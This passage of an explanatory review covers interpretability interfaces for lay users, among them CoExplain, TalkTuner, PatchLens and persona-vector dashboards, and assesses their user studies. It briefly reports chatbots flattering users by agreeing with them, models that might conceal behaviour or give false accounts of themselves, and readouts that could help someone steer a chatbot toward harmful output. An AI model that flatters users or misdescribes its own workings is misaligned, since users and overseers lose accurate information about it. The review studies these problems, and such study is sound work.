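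Many different networks could produce the same list. If a user says that the word "agents" should count for more, it is easy to raise one weight in the simple model, but this doesn't settle which of the network's parameters to change or by how much. LIMEADE avoids the problem by turning the advice into new training examples. In a recommender for computer science papers, it works like this:

1. Under each recommended paper, the program shows four terms that helped to raise the paper's score in the simple model.
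2. The user clicks "thumbs up" beside "agents".
3. The program finds the 100 papers in which "agents" is most prominent and averages the lists of numbers that represent them.
4. It adds this average to the user's history as though it were a paper she had liked, and retrains the recommender.

The evidence that such advice improves a model is mixed. In tests on twenty image tasks, such as recognising giraffes, a program simulated the user. When the model started with two labelled pictures, the program's advice raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for labelling two more pictures. When the model started with ten, advice had no significant advantage.

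Twenty-one people from university computer science mailing lists then tried the paper recommender with and without LIMEADE. All of them felt more in control with it, and 18 found it more transparent. But when they rated recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, the ratings did not differ significantly and slightly favoured the version without advice. Advice did have a small benefit in records from 30 other reading lists. Nobody tested whether users could predict the recommender's choices, so they may have found it more transparent without understanding it.

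Lee and colleagues also found a conflict between explaining accurately and giving users new terms to respond to. If a user approves the term "fairness", papers on fairness rise up the list, and "fairness" soon fills the explanations, leaving her nothing new to approve or reject. The researchers therefore had the program mix in less influential terms, making the explanations somewhat less faithful so that they would be more useful for giving advice. Someone who thinks accuracy comes first would find this hard to accept.

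### Rewriting the rules

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026; XAI is short for "explainable AI") presents CoExplain, a newer system that lets people edit the whole explanation. CoExplain translates between a neural network and a decision tree that users see as a flow chart.

CoExplain explains the network with a proxy, a simpler model that stands in for it. The proxy is a tree trained on the network's predictions instead of the correct answers, so it copies the network's mistakes too. Users can add, delete and change the tree's questions, and CoExplain then builds a new network from the edited tree.

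Suppose a user writes the rule that people have a high income if they are at least 40 years old and work at least 45 hours a week. Each condition becomes a pair of units in the network's first layer, one for "yes" and one for "no". The next layer combines the conditions along each path through the tree. If p is 1 when the person is at least 40, q is 1 when she works at least 45 hours, and each is otherwise 0, then

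p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

which equals 1 only if both conditions hold. The last layer adds up the paths that lead to the same answer. The user's threshold of 40 is now a parameter of the network, so training can adjust it.

The user can then ask for improvements. CoExplain trains the network further, adjusting either the thresholds alone or the whole structure, and shows the result as a second flow chart that she can accept in full or in part. When it reorganises the structure, the training tries to minimise

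errors on the data + λ₁ × disagreement with the user's answers + λ₂ × distance from the user's tree

The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and changes it takes to turn one tree into the other. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders. High settings keep the result close to what she wrote, and low settings give the data more influence. An earlier study with 14 people had shown the need for such help. Most of them preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones but had trouble choosing thresholds.

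The main study had 43 participants aged 19 to 30, all from one university. The three tasks were predicting who has a high income, which houses are expensive and who has heart disease. The researchers gave everyone guideline rules based on one part of the data and trained the AI on another part, so participants started with beliefs that didn't match the AI. Fifteen people could only read the AI's rules, 14 wrote and edited rules without help, and 14 used CoExplain. Everyone predicted the AI's answers on 20 cases per task, first with the rules hidden and then in view. The first two rows below are simple averages over the three tasks.

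| | Reading only | Editing alone | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, rules hidden | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| Correct predictions, rules shown | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 79% | 60% | 70% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline data | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| Edits separating the AI's rules from the guidelines | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Average editing time | None | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

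People who only read the rules kept the AI that was most accurate on its original kind of data. People who edited the rules alone brought them closest to the guidelines, but their AI's accuracy on the original kind of data, where each question had two possible answers, fell to 60%. People who edited with CoExplain recovered about half of that loss and spent less than half as long editing. Both editing groups were much better than the readers at predicting their AI's answers.

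Chen and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the "generation effect", the tendency to learn material better by producing it than by reading it. But the groups were predicting different AIs. The readers' AI conflicted with the guidelines they had just learned, while the system had rebuilt the editors' AI from their own rules. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Editing closed much of the belief gap by changing the model to fit the person's beliefs. This helps someone who wants the model to work her way, but not a loan applicant whose lender won't let him change the model.

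Interviews with the CoExplain group give some evidence that participants learned. One participant at first couldn't see why the AI gave age so little priority, but later concluded that age was not a strong factor. Another decided to go along with the AI after noticing that it kept rejecting age, which may have been learning or just giving in. Participants accepted about 90% of the changes CoExplain proposed.

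### A model that teaches its user

All these systems rely on the user to notice what she doesn't understand. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should take the initiative by tracking what the user knows and misunderstands during a conversation, and using this to help her build a better mental model of it. For example, if the home buyer treats the model's agreement as a sign that she is right, the model might warn her against this and suggest that she ask again without giving her opinion.

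The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, present the proposal as an agenda with hypothetical examples, and they report no experiment.

There is some evidence that conversation helps, though not from a test of this kind of teacher. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) found that lay users understood a model's decisions significantly better after a dialogue than after a fixed explanation. It also reports the largest gains among people who asked specific questions about individual attributes, though these may have been the most curious participants. Since participants asked about the model and did not edit it, the improvement can't have come from the model being changed to fit their beliefs better, as it could have in the CoExplain study.

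Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives up some completeness. A conversation may never reach an important behaviour, particularly if the model conceals it, so they recommend examining the network directly when safety stakes are high. Their approach also depends on a cooperative model, and even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its behaviour accurately. They compare this to native speakers, who produce correct sentences but struggle to state the rules of grammar. The home buyer's chatbot could therefore give her a false explanation of its own behaviour, even if it tailors that explanation to her.

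As one safeguard, they suggest that researchers question a model while altering its internals, as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery, and compare the model's account of itself with the effects of their changes. The home buyer can check the chatbot's account on a smaller scale by rewording her question.

Conversational methods are also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies affect everything that follows and no two conversations will be the same. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, letting the user discuss it with the model, and then asking her to predict it for new inputs. This is close to the test the first view recommends, so supporters of the two views could agree on whether a conversation had worked.

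### Learning about the model or about its controls

Depending on what people change, they might learn only how to work an interface. When the home buyer rewords her question, the chatbot's parameters stay the same, so the replies are evidence about the chatbot she will go on using. She can still draw the wrong conclusion from one or two replies, especially if she changes several things at once or the program picks words partly at random. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) notes that tools for changing a model's input and watching its output still require a basic grasp of machine learning, such as how inputs relate to outputs.

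People who edit a proxy learn about the model only as far as the two agree. CoExplain's trees gave the same answers as its networks in about 97% of cases, but those networks had only about 150 units, and the trees were at most four levels deep. The researchers say the method does not directly extend to language, and any flow chart the home buyer could edit would probably be a poor match for a chatbot with billions of parameters.

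More control doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), users chose which parts of an image a classifier should attend to, watched its answer change, and then decided whether to accept its original answer. This control did not always improve the combined accuracy of user and classifier. The 24 participants in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) found that interactive explanations helped them explore a bird-identification model, but some controls overwhelmed them at times.

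The two studies that measured understanding most directly each lacked a control that the other had. EluciDebug's users answered questions about a version of the program that they had never edited, so their own changes could not have made the answers easier. But the comparison group saw no explanations, so reading alone might have produced the same improvement. CoExplain's study included a group that only read, but it tested the editors on AIs they had changed. A better experiment would let one group edit a copy of a model while another only read about it for the same length of time, then ask both to predict the original's outputs. So far, the evidence that editing helps people get the model they want is stronger than the evidence that it helps them understand the one they were given. The same question arises for tools such as TalkTuner and PatchLens, which let people change a network's internal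 representations without going through a proxy.

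## Tools that let non-experts read and change internal representations

CoExplain lets users edit a flow chart and builds a network to match it. TalkTuner and PatchLens instead work on a language model's activations. TalkTuner is a chatbot with a side panel that shows the model's inferences about the user and lets the user override them. PatchLens shows activations as words and lets the user copy activations from one sentence into another.

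Both tools need a readout, which turns an internal representation into something a person can read, and a way to change the activations. The changes are temporary and don't alter the model's parameters. The techniques come from interpretability research. Specialists know roughly how far to trust each one, but the home buyer doesn't, so she could easily conclude too much from a dial or a word on a screen.

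### Probes

A probe uses weights learned from labelled conversations to turn activations into a score between 0 and 1. For activations h₁, h₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the score is

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a layer has only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, and the weights for "college" are 0.5, 1 and 0.2. The weighted sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, which σ converts to a score of about 0.65.

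The score means only that these activations resemble those from conversations labelled "college". Someone would still have to check that the model uses the information, as Jacqueline Harding's tests require.

A probe also covers only the trait and categories its builders chose. In *Inside the Black Box*, Weaver (2025) reports that workshop participants noted that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. The model may stereotype its users, or the conversations used to train the probe may contain stereotypes, and the score looks the same in both cases.

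### The logit lens

The last step of a language model's calculation turns the final layer's activations into a score for every word or fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to the earlier layers too. If W is the table of numbers that the model uses in the last step, and h is the list of activations at an earlier layer, the lens in outline computes

probabilities = softmax(W × h)

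where softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is an estimate of what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. According to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, the early layers often produce words that seem unrelated to the prompt, and the later ones converge on the final answer.

Words are easier to read than scores but just as easy to misread. The top word at layer 10 may be gone by layer 30, because later layers can overwrite it. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top words. The lens can only give single words or fragments, so it can't directly express an idea like "this user has already made up her mind".

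### Readouts in sentences

A verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations as its input and describes them in words. In principle, the home buyer could ask it anything. One method of training a verbaliser is LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt developed. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the method has three steps:

1. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as a goal or a persona, along with a question about that attribute and the correct answer.
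2. The target model processes the prompt, and the researchers record its activations.
3. The researchers train the verbaliser to give the correct answer when it receives the activations and the question.

For instance, the prompt might tell the target model to agree with whatever a user says. The question would then be "How will the model treat a user's opinions?" and the answer would be "It will agree with them." One limitation is that the verbaliser may do worse on activations unlike those it learned from.

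In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text around an activation, and found that each addition improved them. In their main illustration, the target model plays Taboo and has to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The verbaliser reveals both the secret word and the model's goal from the activations.

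The researchers knew the secret word in that example, so they could check the answer. Without such a check, it is hard to tell where an answer came from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that a verbaliser can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. If the home buyer asked whether the chatbot took her for a beginner, the verbaliser might recover her question about variable rates and infer from it that she sounded like one. The answer would then reflect the verbaliser's inference about her instead of the chatbot's.

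Natural language autoencoders do not need questions with known answers. They consist of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train them together to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual way to score them, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and guessing the average activation every time would score 0.

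This training rewards descriptions for helping the second model rebuild the activation, not for being true. The second model can still rebuild most of the activation from a description with a false detail. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found the descriptions readable and informative for three Claude models. But the descriptions also made verifiably false claims about the model's input, and further training did not reduce how often they did so.

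In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with extensions to the method, some of which let it draw on several layers and positions at once. They also tested whether the descriptions could reveal, for example, that a hint had misled the model. Results on all their tests improved early in training, but some could get worse again if training continued for long.

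For non-experts, sentences are probably the riskiest kind of readout, because a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. A bare score at least gives readers a reason to ask what it measures. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, share Jacovi and colleagues' worry that such wording makes software seem human, and note that verbaliser users are now mainly expert auditors.

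### Steering and patching

In symbols, steering the activations h along a direction d gives

new h = h + N × d

N sets the strength of the push. Pushing the three activations from the probe example along the probe's weights with N = 2 changes them from 2, −1 and 3 to 3, 1 and 3.4. The weighted sum rises from 0.6 to 3.18, and the score for "college" rises from 0.65 to 0.96.

Pushing a model's internal representation along a probe's own weights always raises that probe's score, so a higher score doesn't show that the direction affects the model's output. To find out, the user has to check the reply. If it changes in the expected way, the model probably uses something that lies along that direction, though steering can also affect unrelated behaviour.

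Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. A researcher chooses a source prompt and a target prompt that differ as little as possible but lead to different outputs. She runs both, then runs the target prompt again with one activation copied from the source run. If the output shifts towards that of the source run, the copied activation was enough to cause the shift. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else.

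Patching doesn't require anyone to choose a direction in advance, but it replaces the whole activation. A successful patch therefore shows that some part of the activation mattered but doesn't identify which part.

### TalkTuner

TalkTuner displays the four user traits that Chen and colleagues probed in LLaMa2Chat-13B: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each trait has a few possible values. Age, for example, can be child, adolescent, adult or older adult. The panel shows the model's current estimates, with a confidence level for each, and updates them as the conversation goes on. According to Weaver, mentioning a transistor radio might be enough to move a user into "older adult".

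To get a reading, the program adds an unfinished sentence about the trait, hidden from the user, to the end of the conversation and applies the probe to the activations at that point. The reading therefore shows what the model would be likely to output about the user if prompted, which may differ from the information it is using to write the reply.

A user who disagrees with a guess can pin the trait to another value, which then stays fixed as the conversation continues. Each time the chatbot replies, TalkTuner steers the activations towards that value at several layers in the second half of the network. The directions used for steering differ from those used to read the trait for the panel's display. Chen and colleagues learned the steering directions from the activations at the end of the user's own message because these changed the replies more reliably.

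The home buyer could use TalkTuner to test one explanation of the chatbot's behaviour. It has no control for knowledge of mortgages, so the closest test would be to set her education to a higher level and ask about variable rates again. If the answer became more detailed, she would have some evidence that the chatbot had been simplifying its answers because of its guess about her. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the chatbot would probably keep agreeing with her even after the change.

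In the user study, 19 people tried a plain version of the chatbot, a version that displayed the guesses and a version that let them change the guesses. They appreciated seeing the internal state, felt more in control, and used the panel to uncover biased behaviour. Seven said it made the chatbot more transparent. The guesses generally became more accurate as a conversation went on, which pleased some people and unsettled others. One participant found "an uncomfortable element" in the thought of being analysed from behind a screen. Another said that if the chatbot was going to make guesses anyway, they would rather see and adjust them.

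These findings describe how people experienced the tool and don't show that participants could predict the chatbot's replies any better afterwards. LIMEADE's users also felt more in control, yet did not rate its recommendations any higher. The bias that participants uncovered is stronger evidence, because someone who changes one trait and gets a different answer to the same question has seen the difference directly. Martin Wattenberg, who led the project with Fernanda Viégas, told Weaver that the same system can give "diametrically opposed answers" depending only on who the user is.

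### A model of the user and a model of the system

The idea for TalkTuner came from a conversation in Portuguese. Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a formal work event, and it recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it began addressing her as a woman. She would not have seen the switch in English, which rarely requires speakers to mark the gender of the person they are addressing.

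In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) guessed that ChatGPT had an internal representation of the user's gender, and that mentioning a dress had changed its value. They acknowledged that the behaviour alone did not prove this, since a purely statistical program with a long enough memory for text would do the same. They called the network's representation of the user the User Model, and its representation of itself, such as whether it is currently writing fiction or fact, the System Model.

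In a widely reported conversation, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user, "You have not been a good user", and said of itself, "I have been a good Bing". The first statement suggests that the chatbot's User Model held a judgement of the user, and the second suggests that its System Model held a judgement of itself. Viégas and Wattenberg proposed that chatbots should display the state of both models while people talk to them, as a car displays its speed and warns of low fuel. A negative judgement of the user, for example, could set off a warning.

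Viégas and Wattenberg described their argument as tentative and untested, and at the time they had no specific evidence of either model in a large system. Chen and colleagues later provided some for the User Model. The System Model is harder to define precisely, partly because Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately kept it loose, including any feature related to the system's overall behaviour. Their definition covers both how a model behaves and how it represents itself internally, and these can differ. A model may tend to agree with people without representing that tendency internally. It could also represent itself as accurate when it is often wrong, and a panel that displayed this representation would reassure people without good reason.

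The home buyer has two questions, and each calls for a different display. TalkTuner displays only the User Model, which might help explain why the answers she got were simple. To learn why the chatbot agreed with her, she would need to know whether it was assessing her claim or going along with it, which has more to do with the system than with her.

Viégas and Wattenberg suggest deciding what to leave off the panel by asking whether each piece of information is true, necessary and kind. A programmer might find an accurate estimate of his skill insulting, for example. But they argue that errors and instability are reasons to show a representation. The cars drawn on a Tesla's screen sometimes flicker between lanes at a stop light, which reminds the driver that the system's picture of the road is imperfect. Similarly, if a chatbot's estimate of its user keeps switching between "child" and "adult",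 she has good reason to state her age.

Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, considered how people might misuse such displays. A user who wants a chatbot to produce something harmful could watch the readouts to see which prompts were bringing it closer. They think the benefits outweigh this risk, just as a speedometer is worth having even though it may tempt some drivers to see how fast the car will go. A company could also exploit the readouts. The lawyer Jonathan Zittrain, whom Weaver quotes, imagines a car dealer's chatbot with a confident estimate of how much a buyer is willing to spend. The same information would be just as useful to a mortgage seller.

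### PatchLens

PatchLens runs in a web browser and combines the logit lens with activation patching. Models run on remote servers, so people can examine models with up to 405 billion parameters without writing code. The screen shows a grid for each prompt. Each row is a word or fragment of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell shows the logit lens's top word for that position. Clicking a cell opens a ranked list of words. Dragging a cell onto the other prompt's grid copies its activation there.

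The standard example uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters:

1. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the model predicts "Paris".
2. The target prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model predicts "Rome".
3. The user finds the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 and drags it onto the cell for "um", the last fragment of "Colosseum", at the same layer.
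4. PatchLens runs the target prompt again with that one activation replaced, and the model now predicts "Paris".

This result is striking for anyone who thinks of a chatbot as looking up facts, because the prompt on the screen still mentions the Colosseum. But it establishes only that changing one activation, at one layer and one position, was enough to change the answer for one pair of prompts. It doesn't show that the model keeps the information only there, or that the same cell would matter for the Taj Mahal. To find out, researchers repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and prompts.

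The experiment also doesn't show what the activation contained. The logit lens ranked "France" first in the cell that the user moved, and "Paris" only third. The patch copied all of the activation's more than 8,000 numbers. These may have encoded the city itself, or they may have encoded the landmark, with later layers supplying the city. The output would be "Paris" in either case. Lincroft and colleagues write that the user learns that the output depended on the words she read in the cell, but the experiment supports only the claim that it depended on the activation as a whole.

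A patch that changes nothing is even harder for a beginner to interpret. A researcher would conclude that the information was elsewhere and try another cell, but a beginner can't tell whether the information was elsewhere, the prompt was badly chosen, or the software was faulty.

The prompts must also lead to a single, predictable next word. A prompt that ends with a complete sentence will probably produce a punctuation mark, and if an answer is made up of several fragments, only the first will appear. To investigate the chatbot's agreement, the home buyer would need two prompts that differ only in her stated opinion and stop just before a one-word verdict on variable rates, which few people would think to write without help.

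### A workshop with philosophers

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The students had no background in machine learning research and worked in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of potentially interesting behaviour using their own prompts. To look for stereotypes, one student gave the model the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several earlier layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

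One student could not see how to draw a general conclusion about the model from their results. Another produced so many graphs that there wasn't time to look at them all. Several wanted to change the model's internals as well as observe them, which is partly why PatchLens includes patching. Some students said they trusted the technique because of the people running the workshop, not because of its output. Like the home buyer faced with an expert's evidence, they had no way to check it themselves.

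Some students became more confident that they could explain how a language model produces text, but those who had been most confident at the start became less so. One wrote, "I am now more aware of how confused I am". Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a correction of earlier overconfidence, because the same students were making competent observations. That is plausible, but they did not test the students' knowledge, so the lens may simply have confused some of them.

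### The comparison with Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a widely used teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small and old language model, in the browser. Its animated diagrams show the network's parts and how data flows through them. Users can change the text and some settings but cannot alter the activations. In an earlier study by the tool's developers, people who used it answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had read a blog post or watched a video.

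The 61 participants, recruited online, had no formal background in AI, though 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned them to the two tools. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
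| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Reported trouble operating the tool | 34% | 10% |
| Reported jargon or missing background | 9% | 45% |

PatchLens users got 1.22 fewer answers right on average than Transformer Explainer users, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero, running from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. This doesn't establish that the tools taught equally well, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 2.2 questions or more. The data are consistent with a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer, but at most a very small one for PatchLens. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much either group learned.

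The questions may have been slightly unfair to PatchLens. One used the word "weights", which Transformer Explainer teaches and PatchLens's tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 out of 12. A bigger problem is that the test covered how language models work in general. No question involved interpreting a patch or predicting its result, so the test didn't measure the main thing PatchLens lets people do.

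More worryingly, PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, although they answered fewer questions correctly. With both measures on the same scale, their self-ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. One of the largest gaps was on the difference between a model sounding confident and being correct, which the home buyer most needs to understand. However, the researchers ran no statistical tests on individual topics, and most topics had only one question.

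The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. This may be due to the tutorial as much as to the access to activations, because every unit of PatchLens's tutorial suggested that users try a prompt of their own, while Transformer Explainer opened with a ready-made sentence. That makes it harder to call the difference PatchLens's main success, as someone might if they think that people understand a model by questioning it.

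Lincroft and colleagues largely accept this, and conclude that people explore when a tool has shown them what kinds of question to ask. Many of the new prompts were variations on the tutorial's examples. After a unit about what the model can and can't remember, one participant tried "My favorite color is Purple. Wait, what is my favorite color?" Twelve people wrote factual sentences for the model to complete, like those about landmarks. They had learned a form of question they could fill with their own content, which is useful but less than knowing how to design an experiment.

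People also had to learn to use PatchLens, and they struggled more with its controls than with the subject. Its average usability score was 59.1 out of 100, and both it and Transformer Explainer scored below the usual benchmark of 68. One participant spent a long time dragging and still didn't think it had worked. But PatchLens users found their session less mentally demanding than Transformer Explainer users did, and few complained about technical terms.

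### Few such tools are for the public

Huang and colleagues group tools like these under the name Neural Representation Interaction. They classify them by what the user does (inspect, steer or make a more targeted edit), which part of the network is involved, what that part supposedly represents, and the purpose. TalkTuner, for instance, lets people inspect and steer activations that represent information about the user, for control and auditing.

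Only three of the eleven interfaces that Huang and colleagues list are for lay users. These are TalkTuner and two versions of Neural Transparency, which displays a chatbot's predicted personality traits in a circular "sunburst" chart. Of the three, only TalkTuner lets people change anything. The other eight include Circuit Tracer, which researchers use to follow a computation through a network and alter it along the way. The list is a set of examples and leaves out PatchLens, so it doesn't establish what share of all interfaces are for lay users. But Huang and colleagues also conclude from their wider review that most existing interfaces serve expert auditors.

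One reason may be a lack of demand. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that lay users generally prefer signs of a model's confidence and some context to explanations of its internals. People might be more interested in the internals if a tool started from their own questions. Huang and colleagues imagine one called Latent Mirror, whose user wonders why an assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. The tool finds that the model has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom she mentioned once, and lets her suppress the inference to see whether the suggestions change. Nobody has built it, and it would need more reliable readouts than current ones.

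Access is a more immediate obstacle. TalkTuner and PatchLens both need a model whose activations outsiders can read and change, and the companies behind leading commercial chatbots don't generally allow this. What people learn from an open model may not apply to the product they use, where other software adds hidden instructions and search results to the conversation. Several of the philosophy students doubted that the logit lens applied to their questions, because the model in the workshop was not a chat assistant.

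The home buyer would therefore need the company running her chatbot to provide the panel, and the company would choose which dials to put on it. Participants at the workshop Weaver describes proposed giving users access to the traits a model infers about them, and creating policy incentives for companies to open their models. Zittrain has suggested that people could demand this information about themselves from companies, along with the means to correct it.

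## Whether seeing internal states corrects people's beliefs

Lincroft and colleagues' PatchLens study did not show whether non-experts learn anything from looking inside a model, because its knowledge test was inconclusive. Two studies from the MIT Media Lab come closer to answering this. They compared people's descriptions of a particular chatbot with readouts of its activations, and are the most direct measurements so far of the belief gap for internal states.

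*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) had 80 people design a chatbot and predict its personality. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), here called the multi-turn study, had 246 people talk to ready-made chatbots. Both studies depend on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for character traits.

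### From activations to a score

A persona vector is an arrow between two averages, like the "beginner" direction described earlier. For empathy, the researchers built it like this:

1. A language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions. One instruction in a pair might tell the chatbot to respond with deep understanding, and the other to be detached, focus only on facts and dismiss the person's feelings.
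2. The chatbot answered 40 questions under each instruction, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. This produced 400 replies.
3. A different language model rated each reply from 0 to 100 for empathy, and the researchers discarded replies that fell on the wrong side of 50.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining empathetic replies, did the same for the detached ones, and subtracted:

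v = mean activations when the trait is expressed − mean activations when its opposite is expressed

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used much the same recipe for a list of 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic".

To score a prompt, the program takes the activations a at the prompt's last word or fragment and projects them onto v, which means measuring how far they lie along the arrow:

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖

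Here a · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in a and v, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average 4 and 3 over the empathetic replies and 1 and −1 over the detached ones. The persona vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If a prompt produces the activations (2, 1), then a · v = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and the score is 10 / 5 = 2. The multi-turn study divides by the square of the length instead, which gives 10 / 25 = 0.4.

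A prompt that produces (−2, 4) gets the same score, because −2 × 3 + 4 × 4 is also 10. Moving in any direction at right angles to the arrow leaves the score unchanged, and a real model has thousands of such directions.

To make the traits comparable, the researchers also had a language model write prompts that would push each trait to its extremes, then divided every score by the highest one these prompts produced. If the highest is 0.8, the user sees a score of 0.4 as 50% "empathetic". Negative scores appear under the opposite label, "unempathetic". The program reads the activations before the chatbot has written any of its reply, so the score is closer to a forecast of the reply than a measurement of it.

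### Chatbots that people designed themselves

In *Neural Transparency*, American adults each created a chatbot companion to give emotional support in difficult times by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. They then predicted its personality on eight scales from 0 to 10, each running between a trait and its opposite. After that, 42 people saw the scores in a sunburst chart and the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes and could revise the prompt at any time.

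Compared with the scores, people misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. The errors about honesty and sycophancy overlap, because placing a chatbot too close to "honest" also places it too far from "sycophantic". Still, on all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it.

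The study can't show whether the chart improved these predictions, because participants made them only once, before anyone had seen the chart. Afterwards, the two groups gave similar answers when asked how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, but this question measured their confidence rather than their accuracy.

The chart didn't change what people did either. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for the others, and the two groups ended up with similar chatbots. One participant did notice that the chart showed little honesty even though the prompt had asked for it, and said the chatbot then gave false information. But emotional support is an easy assignment, as the researchers point out, and most sensible prompts may have worked well enough.

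People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and after chatting they reported more trust in their chatbots than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The group that saw the chart was already slightly more trusting at the start, though not significantly so, and trust did not grow significantly more in one group than in the other. Even if the chart did raise trust, there is no evidence that it helped people predict the chatbot better.

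### A display that changes during the conversation

The multi-turn study did measure people's accuracy after they had seen a display. It used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. Everyone first talked to a chatbot for ten minutes without any display. For a second conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions:

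- 81 people again had no display, only definitions of the traits.
- 85 people had a static sunburst chart, which the program calculated from the system prompt and never updated.
- 80 people had a chart that changed after every message they sent, a panel that plotted the course of one trait over the conversation, and an alert that marked whichever trait had just changed most.

One chatbot was a helpful assistant and the other was an opinionated character willing to play any role. Each participant met both, in varying order. They rated the six traits from −10 to 10 before each chat, on the basis of the system prompt, and again afterwards. With ratings and scores both converted to a scale from −1 to 1, the researchers calculated

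error = √(mean of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

This is a belief gap like the one in the home buyer example, except that squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. The main measure compared a person's rating after the chat with the average score over the whole conversation.

Without a display, talking to the chatbot did not make people's beliefs about it more accurate. In the first session, their average error rose from 0.57 before the conversation to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues take this to mean that a chatbot's replies alone don't give people an accurate picture of its underlying behaviour. It could also mean that the scores measure something other than what people notice in conversation.

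In the second session, people with either display had smaller errors than people with none (d = −0.36). Here d is the difference between two groups' average errors divided by the typical spread within a group, so a negative value means the first group had smaller errors. If errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. People with the changing display had smaller errors than people with the static one by a similar amount (d = −0.32, or about 59%).

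The advantage of the changing display is the less certain of the two results. It was significant on the main measure, but not when the researchers compared people's ratings with the scores at the start or end of the conversation. They expected this because people were asked to judge the whole conversation, but they recommend that anyone who repeats the study register predictions in advance. The benefits were concentrated among people who talked to the role-playing character, whose scores varied more.

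People without a display rated their own ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end of the study than at the start, on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27. People with displays showed no increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that displays temper overconfidence, which would be valuable because people without them grew more confident while remaining just as inaccurate. However, a significant rise in one group and none in another is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two. *Neural Transparency* directly compared people with and without displays and found no difference in confidence. The results of the two studies also seem to conflict on whether displays make people more trusting.

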